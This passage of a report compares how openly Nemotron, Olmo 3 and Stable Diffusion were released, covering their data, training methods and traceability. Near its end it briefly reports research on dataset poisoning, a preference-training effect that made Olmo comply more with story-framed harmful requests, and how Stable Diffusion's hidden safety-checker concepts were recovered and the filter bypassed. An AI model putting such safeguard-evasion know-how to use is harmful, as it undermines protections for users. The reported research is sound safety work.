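One can see Nemotron as progress because people are already building on it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for Welsh and British users that was built from Nemotron 3 Super. Its training mixture had about 116,000 examples, of which 15,000 came from Nemotron chat data and others from Welsh legislation and proceedings of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. A team like this needs good weights, examples it can legally reuse and working code, all of which NVIDIA provides, and has little use for the 15 private datasets.

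A defender could also argue that NVIDIA might well not release the web text without these conditions. NVIDIA doesn't own the copyright in those pages, and grants no rights to any copyrighted material among them. Being able to cancel the agreement presumably makes publication less risky for the company if a court later rules against this use.

Critics can reply that NVIDIA's description of Nemotron doesn't match those conditions. The company advertises "open weights, training data, and recipes", and its product page calls the models "truly open source". But its own fact sheet, which few customers are likely to read, states that "open source" is inaccurate in the Open Source Initiative's sense and that the pre-training collections are not open datasets in the usual sense.

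A partial release is also a poor basis for an audit. A newspaper that found its articles in the published collections would have good evidence that NVIDIA had used them, but if it found none, they could still be in the unpublished part. A developer could therefore look transparent while revealing very little by releasing only its least controversial data, though there is no evidence that NVIDIA chose which data to release with this in mind.

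The word "open" fits NVIDIA's post-training data, reward models and environments, where the company has gone well beyond Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. "Available for training" would describe the pre-training data more accurately, and researchers would then know to read the agreement before searching the files.

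## Olmo 3: every stage released

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and updated it in December as Olmo 3.1. Ai2 tried to leave no gaps like the private data that anyone studying NVIDIA's Nemotron has to allow for. Heineman (2026), an Ai2 researcher, expects a fully open language model to come with its weights, data, code, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes and documentation. Ai2 calls the whole path from raw text to finished model the "model flow".

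At its release, Olmo 3 was close to the best open-weight models of its size. On Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME maths contest, compared with 70.9% for one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of the same size. It scored lower than the Qwen model on the science test GPQA, 57.5% to 67.3%. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Much larger and stronger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, have come out since.

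### Six stages and their files

Ai2 trained the smaller Olmo 3 model on all 5.93 trillion tokens of a dataset called Dolma 3 Mix, but stopped training the larger one at 5.5 trillion. It also published the pool of 9.3 trillion tokens from which it drew this mixture, and a sample of about 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. To make the mixture, Ai2 cut web text from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion and repeated program code, increasing it from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion. Researchers can use the pool to try a different mixture.

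Mid-training used Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Besides maths and code, it contains instructions and reasoning traces, so even Olmo 3's base model was trained on the sort of material that most people associate with post-training. An outsider who compared the base model with the chatbot without knowing this could easily credit post-training with a skill the model had already begun to learn.

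Ai2 made Dolma 3 Longmino Mix for long-context training by mixing some of the same material with long documents, many of them academic PDFs. The smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens of it and the larger one on 100 billion. This training raised the amount of text the models can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

Ai2 then made three kinds of model from the base weights. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Ai2 trained the RL-Zero models with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning them first, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The names of the post-training datasets all begin with "Dolci".

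| Stage | Datasets | Training code | Time for the 32B Think model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Dolma 3 Mix | OLMo-core | About 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | OLMo-core | About 1.5 days |
| Long-context training | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | OLMo-core | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT, Dolci Instruct SFT | OLMo-core, Open Instruct | About 2 days |
| Preference training | Dolci Think DPO, Dolci Instruct DPO | Open Instruct | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
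| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL, Dolci Instruct RL, Dolci RL-Zero | Open Instruct | About 5 days, then 21 more for Olmo 3.1 |

Ai2 published the weights from the end of each stage, along with intermediate checkpoints and training logs. The tools used around training are in separate code repositories. Duplodocus removes duplicate documents, OLMES tests the models, and decon looks for test questions in the training data.

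### Direct preference optimisation

Meta trained reward models on its preference pairs and then used the models' scores to train Llama 2-Chat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

It starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from a reference copy of itself. That problem has an exact solution:

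*π*(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is an answer to it. The model being trained gives that answer the probability *π*(*y*|*x*), and the reference copy, usually the weights at the end of supervised fine-tuning, gives it *π*₀(*y*|*x*). The reward is *r*(*x*, *y*). A larger *β* holds the model closer to the reference copy, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

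*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. Nobody could calculate *Z*(*x*), because that would mean adding up every answer the model might give. But it has the same value for both answers in a pair, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the loss that Meta used for its reward models, −log σ(*c* − *r*), gives the DPO loss:

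loss = −log σ(*β* log[*π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

The chosen answer is *y*⁺, the rejected one is *y*⁻, and σ is the sigmoid function, as before. At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 1,000 times as likely as it was and the rejected one a thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. Changes of that size can come from small changes to each token. A 500-token answer becomes 1,000 times as likely if each token becomes 1.4% more likely.

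The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, not good in itself. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, illustrate this with a model that scored 76.0% on a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning it on answers from weaker models reduced its score to 46.4%, but training it with DPO on pairs of weak answers raised it to 81.5%. They call this idea delta learning.

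Ai2 used delta learning to make Olmo 3's preference pairs. For the Think models, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Nobody had to compare the answers, because Ai2 assumed the larger model's would usually be better. For the Instruct models, Ai2 added conversations with several turns and controlled the length of the answers to encourage brevity.

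Outsiders can read every preference pair for Olmo 3 Think, but the pairs largely reflect the difference between a large Alibaba model and a small one rather than human judgments. People did make the comparisons for Llama 2, but those aren't public. Lambert's observation that no open model comes with its full human preference data therefore applies to Ai2's release too.

### The release inventory for Olmo 3

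| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, mid-training and long-context data | Released | The mixtures and the larger pools behind them |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | Released | Separate sets for Think and Instruct |
| Preference data | Released | Each prompt with its chosen and rejected answers |
| Reward model | Never made | |
| Reinforcement learning prompts and verifiers | Released | Dolci datasets and scoring code |
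| Data-processing, training and evaluation code | Released | Public repositories |
| Base and post-trained weights | Released | Files for 7 billion and 32 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Released | Copies from every stage |

Ai2 did not need to train a reward model, because DPO works without one and verifiers score the maths and code. During reinforcement learning, an existing language model scores open-ended chat, which no program can check.

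The European Open Source AI Index, an outside assessment that examines models part by part, is consistent with most of this table. It lists the base training data for Olmo 3.1 Think as released and their use as documented, and it describes the fine-tuning data as published "in a well-organized manner".

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Ai2 built OlmoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with the training data and shows documents containing the same word sequences. Ai2 describes it as a way to see where models "may have learned" to produce them. The caution is justified because a match proves that the words were in the data, but the model might have written the same sentence without that document.

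Georgia Tech researchers Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty looked for causes more directly, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026). They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer to a particular question. They sampled about 5.68 million documents across 576 categories and measured their influence on four tests. Answers about social situations drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support threads and other writing about people. Answers to questions testing knowledge of social science drew on much the same expository writing as answers about natural science.

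To check the influence, the team made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on the social test fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. Ai2 doesn't report the size of the drop, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how much the documents mattered. The team may also have sampled from only part of the training data. Ai2 says they sampled from 1.26 billion documents, while Ettinger and colleagues count 3.87 billion in the final mixture.

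Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used the preference data to investigate a safety problem. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one did not. Goodfire's method also found a cluster of prompts for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Preference training had made Olmo more likely to write such stories, an effect nobody would have thought to test for.

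Because every stage of Olmo 3 was released, Goodfire could identify the training examples behind a behavior, change them and retrain the model. Outsiders studying Llama 2's refusals could list possible causes but could not tell which were responsible.

However, finding the examples that seem responsible for a behaviour does not always make it possible to fix it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments that started from an Olmo mid-training checkpoint. The researchers ranked fine-tuning examples by how strongly they seemed to cause a behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. This often worked less well than removing examples at random, even with variants of Goodfire's methods. The experiments concerned broad behaviours and supervised fine-tuning, so they don't refute Goodfire's result on preference pairs.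 They do suggest that a list of responsible examples is a hypothesis until someone retrains the model without them, which requires the data, the code and a suitable checkpoint.

### Checkpoints and Olmicro

Intermediate checkpoints show when a model learned the skills that researchers can measure in its final weights. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers turned an American school curriculum into thousands of narrow maths questions, so that they could follow individual skills instead of one overall score.

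Developers can also use checkpoints to judge how far to trust a test. Ai2 ran its candidate tests on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model with 13 billion weights. A model changes little this late in training, so large swings in its score are mostly noise. Ai2 dropped several tests as a result, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models kept switching between favouring yes and favouring no. Someone with only the final weights would see a single score and could not tell whether noise had raised or lowered it.

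On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five base models made for this kind of research. They have 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and share the same design and training method. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model does no better than guessing on a widely used knowledge test. Ai2 published the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, mostly saved every 1,000 training steps. Pythia has more checkpoints, but its models are much less like the ones people use now.

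Olmicro's main attraction is that its models take little compute to train. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours, so a university group could repeat it several times with different data. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

Small models are useful only if their results help predict those of bigger ones. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of the four smaller models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging, but it is one prediction of an average over many tests, for a model only twice the size of the next largest. The release contains only base models, so anyone studying preference training still needs Olmo 3.

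### Looking for leaked test questions

If a test question was in the training data, a model can answer it from memory, and its score will overstate its ability. When developers keep their data private, only they can check for this. With Olmo 3, anyone can search the training data for test questions.

The problem is especially awkward in research on reinforcement learning, because most public experiments start from open-weight models such as Qwen, whose training data are secret. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards improved test scores as much as correct ones, and suggest leaked test questions as one possible reason. If the model had already seen the answers, almost any further training might lead it to produce them, and a researcher could mistake this for learning to reason.

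Ai2 made the RL-Zero models to avoid this confusion. It searched the pre-training and mid-training data for the questions used in reinforcement learning and removed the overlaps from Dolci RL-Zero. It also set aside four tests that it didn't run on Olmo 3 before release, so that it couldn't tune the model to them, even by accident.

Searching the training data still can't prove that a model never saw a question, because searches usually look for a run of identical words and miss paraphrases and translations. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that models could complete passages word for word even when this method counted them as absent from the training data. Publishing the data lets other people try stricter definitions of a match, but it doesn't settle which definition is right.

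### How open a model must be for science

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask which conclusions researchers can draw from each level of access. They find three problems with closed models:

- Companies change and withdraw them. When researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a test of recognising prime numbers, scores shifted by as much as 60% between versions released three months apart in 2023. Both of the GPT-3.5 versions they tested have since disappeared.
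- Outsiders cannot separate the model from the hidden prompts, filters and tools around it, so they don't know which part produced a result.
- Companies return text but not the full list of probabilities behind it. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher might ask whether it considers "leaves" more probable than "water", and the text of its favourite answer may not reveal that.

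On this account, closed models are good enough for showing that something is possible or for producing an answer that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models. Research into why a model behaves as it does requires at least the weights, and sometimes the training data, code or checkpoints.

The Olmo studies support the last point. Nobody could repeat the Georgia Tech study on Kimi K3, because Moonshot has published none of the documents whose influence the study would measure.

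Michaelov and colleagues overstate how far open weights suffice for evaluation. They say that weights are sufficient, but later acknowledge that an unknown overlap between training and test data can be "a substantial confound". Anyone with the weights can confirm that a model gets 80% on a particular test. But the paper is about conclusions that extend to a model's future behaviour, and a score on familiar questions is weak evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar ones. A researcher with the training data could check whether it contains the test questions, while one with only the weights would need to write new ones.

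In other cases, researchers don't need a fully open model. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that the company also tested Dolci on Llama 3.1 base models, whose pre-training data Meta withheld. This was legitimate because Goodfire wanted to know what the preference data did, and it had the weights from before that stage, the data and the means to run the training itself. Researchers seem to need everything that goes into and comes out of the step they are studying. For preference training, that includes the fine-tuned weights and the preference pairs. Tracing where a fact came from requires the pre-training text.

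A stronger objection to relying on fully open models is that they may not resemble the models people are worried about. A finding about Olmo 3 might not hold for a commercial model that is many times larger and has had far more reinforcement learning. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of this objection, and recommend studying deployed products when the question is how those products affect users. For questions about how training works, it is probably better to get a reliable answer about Olmo and then look for signs of the same thing in other models than to start with a model whose training is unknown.

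### What full release leaves difficult

Few people can afford to use the whole recipe. Besides the $2.75 million for the first 32-billion-weight Think model, the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same hourly price. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. If that were true of Olmo 3, its experiments would have added over $12 million to the cost. Sharing the results of those experiments may save other developers more money than sharing the weights does.

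Repeating the training would also produce a slightly different model. The published mixtures are reconstructions of what Ai2 sampled during training, and the original runs included crashes, restarts and merged checkpoints. Differences in hardware and software can also change the results. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that people can retrain Olmo 3 completely from scratch, which is true if a similar model is enough. Researchers who need the exact model can avoid most of these differences by starting from one of Ai2's checkpoints.

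Ai2 doesn't own most of the text it has published. It can license its own work in collecting and cleaning the pages, but it can't license the rights of the people who wrote them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) explains that copyright usually gives authors control over copying and distribution, with some exceptions. A developer that publishes its training data openly distributes copies of their work, while authors can find out much less about what a developer used if it trains in private. Releasing everything can therefore bring more legal risk than keeping the data secret, even if the pages are the same.

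Ai2 collected the academic PDFs with a crawler that identified itself, obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. A filter for personal information removed 4.9% of the documents it checked. The Common Pile uses only text in the public domain or under an open licence. It contains 8 TB, compared with 36.5 TB for Ai2's cleaned web pages alone, so a developer who wants to avoid the ownership problem has much less text to work with.

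Some of the data that shaped Olmo 3 is also outside Ai2's control. Dolci Think SFT builds on public datasets such as NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training collection, in which other companies' models wrote many of the answers, and the preference pairs came from Qwen. Ai2 can publish what those models wrote but not the data they were trained on. If Olmo 3 has picked up an odd opinion from Qwen, a researcher can find the answer it came from but cannot trace it back through Qwen's own training data.

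### Whether Ai2 will keep pre-training

Fully open models depend on a few organisations willing to pay for them, and events at Ai2 in 2026 raised doubts about its plans. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale and that this was "really hard" inside a non-profit. Hilf also said that work on Olmo would continue and that the programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded.

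Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, later left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he writes that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3, and that fully open post-training recipes are "about as far behind as they ever ..." and falling further behind.

Ai2 has not announced an end to training models from scratch, and most of the evidence suggests it will continue. In May its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in an interview with Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental". The same month Ai2 began using a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA, and a research lead on the Olmo team listed "scaled pretraining" among the plans for the cluster. In October Ai2 released OLMo-core 3, training software for large models that use only some of their weights for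 each token.

Olmicro shows that Ai2 was still pre-training models in November 2026, though the largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth as many weights as the largest Olmo 3 model. Ai2 has the software and computers to train a larger one, but has not said how large its next general-purpose model will be.

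## Stable Diffusion: an image generator made of several networks

Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, consists of three networks with different origins, whereas each version of Olmo 3 is one network. It came with a fourth network that checks the finished picture. Stability AI, a London company, released it in August 2022 with CompVis, the Munich research group behind the method. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the result as "a single file" of a few gigabytes, but an inventory with one line for "the weights" would not show who trained each network or on what data.

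Basdevant and colleagues list Stable Diffusion among models that "lack a language model component". However, one of its three networks does process text, although it cannot generate any.

### From prompt to picture

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* uses the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars" as an example. The text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. OpenAI trained the encoder as half of CLIP, a pair of networks that measure how well a caption fits an image. CompVis reused the encoder and kept its weights fixed while training the rest of the model.

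The denoising network then starts from a grid of random numbers and predicts which part of the grid is noise. A program called a sampler removes some of the predicted noise and passes the grid back to the network. After about 50 rounds, the grid represents a picture. The network has 860 million weights, according to CompVis' notes on the code, copied on GitLink.

The prompt influences each round through a calculation called cross-attention:

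mix = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The network computes *Q* from the grid, and *K* and *V* from the encoded prompt. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives a score for how relevant each token is to each position in the grid. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists being compared, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into proportions that add up to 1. Each position then receives a mixture of the tokens' values, *V*, in those proportions. For example, the area that will become the horse might draw mainly on "horse" and "riding".

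The last network is the autoencoder. Its encoder compresses pictures and its decoder rebuilds them, so making a picture from a prompt uses only the decoder half. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 in all. The compressed grid is 64 by 64 with four values at each position, or 16,384 in all. The denoising network therefore handles 48 times fewer values than it would on pixels.

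This saving made it practical to train the model and run it widely. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the most powerful earlier diffusion models often took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and that much of that computation went to details too fine for people to notice. The researchers tested autoencoders that shrank each side of the picture by factors from 1 to 32. Models with little or no compression learned slowly, and a factor of 32 lost too much information. Stable Diffusion uses a factor of 8.

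Because Stable Diffusion has several networks, it is harder to find the cause of a fault. According to the model card, the model cannot produce legible text and its autoencoder loses detail. To see whether the autoencoder is responsible for the illegible text, a researcher could use it alone to compress and rebuild a photograph of a street sign. If the letters are still legible in the rebuilt photograph, the autoencoder is not the cause.

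The public cannot fully trace some of Stable Diffusion's faults. If it drew nearly every nurse as a woman, the cause might be in the captions used to train the denoising network, which anyone can search, or in the text encoder, which comes from OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million pairs of images and captions used to train it. The model Stability AI released also differs from the one described in the paper that the model card asks people to cite, for which Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder alongside the denoising network.

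### Training on noise and captions

A chatbot's training code hides the next token, while Stable Diffusion's adds noise to a compressed picture:

*z*ₜ = √*a* × *z* + √(1 − *a*) × *ε*

Here *z* is the compressed picture, *ε* is random noise and *z*ₜ is the mixture of the two given to the network. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and *ε*.

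The noise schedule sets *a* at each of 1,000 levels of noise. At each level, *a* falls by a proportion *β*, which rises from 0.00085 to 0.012 over the schedule. At level 500, the picture is multiplied by 0.53 and the noise by 0.85. At level 1,000, the picture is multiplied by 0.07, so almost nothing is left of it. Training on all the levels prepares the network to start from pure noise.

The schedule and the sampler are code, and users can switch samplers without changing the weights. They can also change the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the result. For part of the training, CompVis removed 10% of the captions so that the network also learned to work without a prompt. At each step, the inference code makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, multiplies the difference by the guidance scale, and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt.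 If a value is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Two people with the same weights and prompt can therefore get quite different pictures, and anyone who wants to repeat a test needs these settings and the random starting grid.

CompVis published four checkpoints. It trained version 1-1 on a broad collection of English-captioned images and then on high-resolution ones. It made version 1-2 by training 1-1 further on images that a program had rated as attractive. According to the model card, versions 1-3 and 1-4 were each trained separately from 1-2, and 1-4 had in total 1.17 million training steps of 2,048 images, or about 2.4 billion images counting repeats. Stability AI's announcement instead describes 1-4 as 1-3 with a few extra training steps. Anyone comparing the checkpoints to see what the last stage changed would need to know which account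 is right.

CompVis did not give the first version anything like a chatbot's instruction tuning, which would have meant training it on example requests with ideal pictures or on people's choices between its outputs. Users got better results by writing prompts that resembled web captions, such as the model card's "Astronaut in a jungle, cold color palette, muted colors, detailed, 8k". Later researchers have tried improving the training captions instead, as in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). An inventory of a newer image model should therefore identify who or what wrote its captions.

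### How preference data entered image generation

Human taste affected the first version through the choice of training images. The program that rated their attractiveness had learned to do so from people's scores for other pictures. It worked rather like a reward model, except that CompVis used it to select training data rather than to score the generator's own pictures.

Preference data like that used for chatbots followed in 2023. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model called ImageReward on 137,000 comparisons by experts. Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of users' choices between two generated pictures in a free web application.

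Wallace and colleagues then adapted direct preference optimisation, the method Ai2 used for Olmo 3, to image generators. The original method needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to calculate for a picture made over many steps. They instead used the network's error in predicting the noise added to each picture. Training reduces this error, relative to a reference copy of the model, more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. They trained SDXL, a later Stability AI model, this way on about 850,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, and human judges preferred its pictures to the original model's.

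Outsiders can study real human preferences more easily for pictures than for chatbot answers, because there is little public data on the latter. But the people who used a free image generator in 2023 may have had unusual tastes, and developers who collect their own comparisons seldom publish them.

### LAION-5B, a dataset of links

The images came from LAION-5B, a dataset made by the German non-profit LAION with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face. LAION searched Common Crawl for images with alt-text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see a picture (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022). It downloaded the images, used CLIP to measure how well each matched its description, and discarded about 90% of the roughly 50 billion pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions.

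CLIP therefore influenced Stable Diffusion twice, by helping to select the training images and by interpreting the prompts. Stability AI removed the second dependency in version 2.0 by using a text encoder from OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION's data. That version appeared barely three months after the first (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). Such a substitute can be nearly as good as the original. Schuhmann and colleagues' largest reproduction scored 75.2% on ImageNet, a test of labelling images, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's version.

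LAION published the captions, links, image sizes and several automatic scores, but none of the images. *Appendix (LAION-5B)* states that LAION had not saved the raw data, had too many images to archive, and could not guarantee that they would stay online. A user with ten machines could download them in about a week.

A list of links gets less useful as the links stop working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the links it tried were dead. Some files that do download are unusable. For DataComp, a newer dataset of the same kind, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) therefore counts successful downloads separately from images that also open properly and pass quality checks.

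A working link may also lead to a different picture. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that 183 million of the 408 million images in an earlier LAION dataset, about 45%, had changed between its release in November 2021 and August 2022. This count included harmless changes such as resizing, and they found no sign of deliberate tampering in the websites they checked. They recommended publishing a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Users could then reject altered files, though a strict check would also reject images that had only been resized.

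LAION calculated hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023. Since it had not kept the original downloads, the hashes probably describe the files as they were then, some months after Stable Diffusion was trained. Researchers can search the captions that the model learned from, but they cannot be certain of seeing the same images. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, which tries to identify images the model was trained on, acknowledges this problem.

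Because the dataset contains links to images, people can withdraw a picture from future downloads by having it deleted from the website that hosts it. LAION's datasheet says that this automatically removes the image from the dataset, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the caption remains available, and a caption can contain a name or other personal details. People who downloaded the picture earlier also still have it.

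Some datasets avoid dead links by including the images themselves. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) presents CommonCatalog, a dataset of images whose Creative Commons licences allow them to be copied and shared. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an archive of public-domain images whose curators replace any image they have to remove with a similar one. The archive has about 12 million images and is much less varied than LAION-5B, which has nearly 500 times as many.

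### The illegal images

On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published an investigation of LAION-5B, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). It reports many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material, and further candidates that outside organisations later verified. The total was 1,008 links. The main method compared hashes with databases of known material, so the researchers did not have to view it.

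LAION had tried to filter out such material before publication. LAION (2023) announced that it had withdrawn its datasets when it learned of the findings, and stressed that they contained only links to images. But using the datasets as intended meant downloading the images. Thiel told 404 Media, in a report copied by the AI Incident Database, that anyone who had downloaded them all would have illegal ones unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it.

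In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations and Stanford supplied hashes of known material, and LAION compared them with the hashes it had calculated in 2023. It removed 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report. Many of the other matching links were probably dead. LAION also removed tens of millions of other pairs as a precaution, so people with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

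Hugging Face now asks people to share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading the cleaned files. But nobody can make the owners of old copies clean them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that cleaning a dataset or stopping its spread is hard when no central authority hosts the images.

Cleaning a dataset does not change the weights of models already trained on it. Stanford recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

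Publishing the links allowed outsiders to discover the illegal images, but it also led other developers to download them unknowingly. Only OpenAI can find out whether its 400 million pairs contain anything similar. LAION now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web first check it against hash lists from child-protection organisations. If LAION had done this in 2022, it could have avoided much of the harm and still let outsiders inspect the data.

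### Adapter weights

Basdevant and colleagues call the burst of development that can follow a release of weights "the stable diffusion moment". Much of that development consisted of adapters, small files that change a large model's behaviour.

The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models at Microsoft. A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix, *W*₀, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

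*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank, *r*, is a small number that the developer chooses. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a matrix of the same size as *W*₀, but the adapter stores only *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

In OpenAI's GPT-3, one such matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. With a rank of 4, an adapter for it has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only two matrices in each layer. Their adapter took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

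The method works because fine-tuning for one task seems to need only a simple change to each matrix. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a model called RoBERTa-large, training 0.8 million weights, and it averaged 89.0 on a set of language tests. Full fine-tuning, which trains 355 million weights, averaged 88.9.

An adapter for an image generator might add a painter's style or a particular character. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people share a growing number of adapters on Civitai, a website for image models, and on Hugging Face. However, an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1 does not fit version 2, because version 2's text encoder produces longer lists of numbers, so the matrices that receive them have a different shape.

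An inventory should list each adapter separately and name the model it modifies, because the adapter has its own training images and licence. The base model's training data still comes from LAION. Users can add *BA* to *W*₀ permanently, which produces an ordinary weights file. Unless they document the change, other people may not realise that the file includes an adapter.

### The release inventory for Stable Diffusion in 2022

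| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Links and captions | Released | LAION's files; the cleaned version of 2024 is released with conditions |
| Training images as downloaded | Described only | Links, sizes and scores, but no copies |
| Data-collection code | Released | LAION's public repositories |
| Training and inference code | Released | Public repositories, with the noise schedule and main settings |
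| Text encoder weights | Released | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Text encoder training data | Described only | The number of pairs and a brief account of their collection |
| Autoencoder weights | Released with conditions | Part of the main download |
| Denoising network weights | Released with conditions | Four checkpoints |
| Instruction-tuning data, preference data and reward model | Never made | |
| Safety checker weights | Released with conditions | A separate network, switched on by default |
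| Safety checker's list of concepts | Withheld | Numerical codes without the words behind them |

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence sets the conditions. It allows commercial use but prohibits the harmful uses it lists. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence.

The safety checker compares each finished picture with a set of unwanted concepts and blocks close matches. According to DeepInfra's copy of the model card, each concept has a "hand-engineered weight". The developers hid the list of concepts to make the filter harder to defeat. Rando and colleagues recovered the concepts in 2022 and found that the filter covered sexual content but not violence. Hiding the list made this gap harder for honest users to notice and did little to stop misuse, since anyone running the model could switch the checker off.

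### Image and video models in 2025 and 2026

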